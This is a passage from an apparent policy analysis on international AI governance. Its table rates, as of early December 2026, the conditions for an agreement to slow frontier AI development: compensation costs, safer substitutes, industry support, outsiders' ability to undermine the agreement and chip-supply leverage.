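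The table below rates each condition as of early December 2026. It rates cost separately for states with and without frontier developers, and splits leverage into the harm outsiders could do and the pressure that chip supply could put on them.

| Condition | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small bill for states without frontier developers | Present | About $250 million a year in the worked example, though recipients may ask for much more |
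| Small bill for compensating frontier states | Absent | Losses could run to tens of billions of dollars, and nobody can audit lost profits |
| Safer substitutes | Partly present | Narrow and older models exist, but hosted access still requires somebody to build the frontier model |
| Industry support | Partly present | Three company leaders back a slowdown, but the signed commitments cover only internal controls and audits |
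| Harm that outsiders could do | Partly present | A few host states and would-be developers could undermine an agreement, but most countries could not |
| Trade pressure through chips | Partly present | Supply is highly concentrated, but current controls do not reward safety and China is building its own chips |
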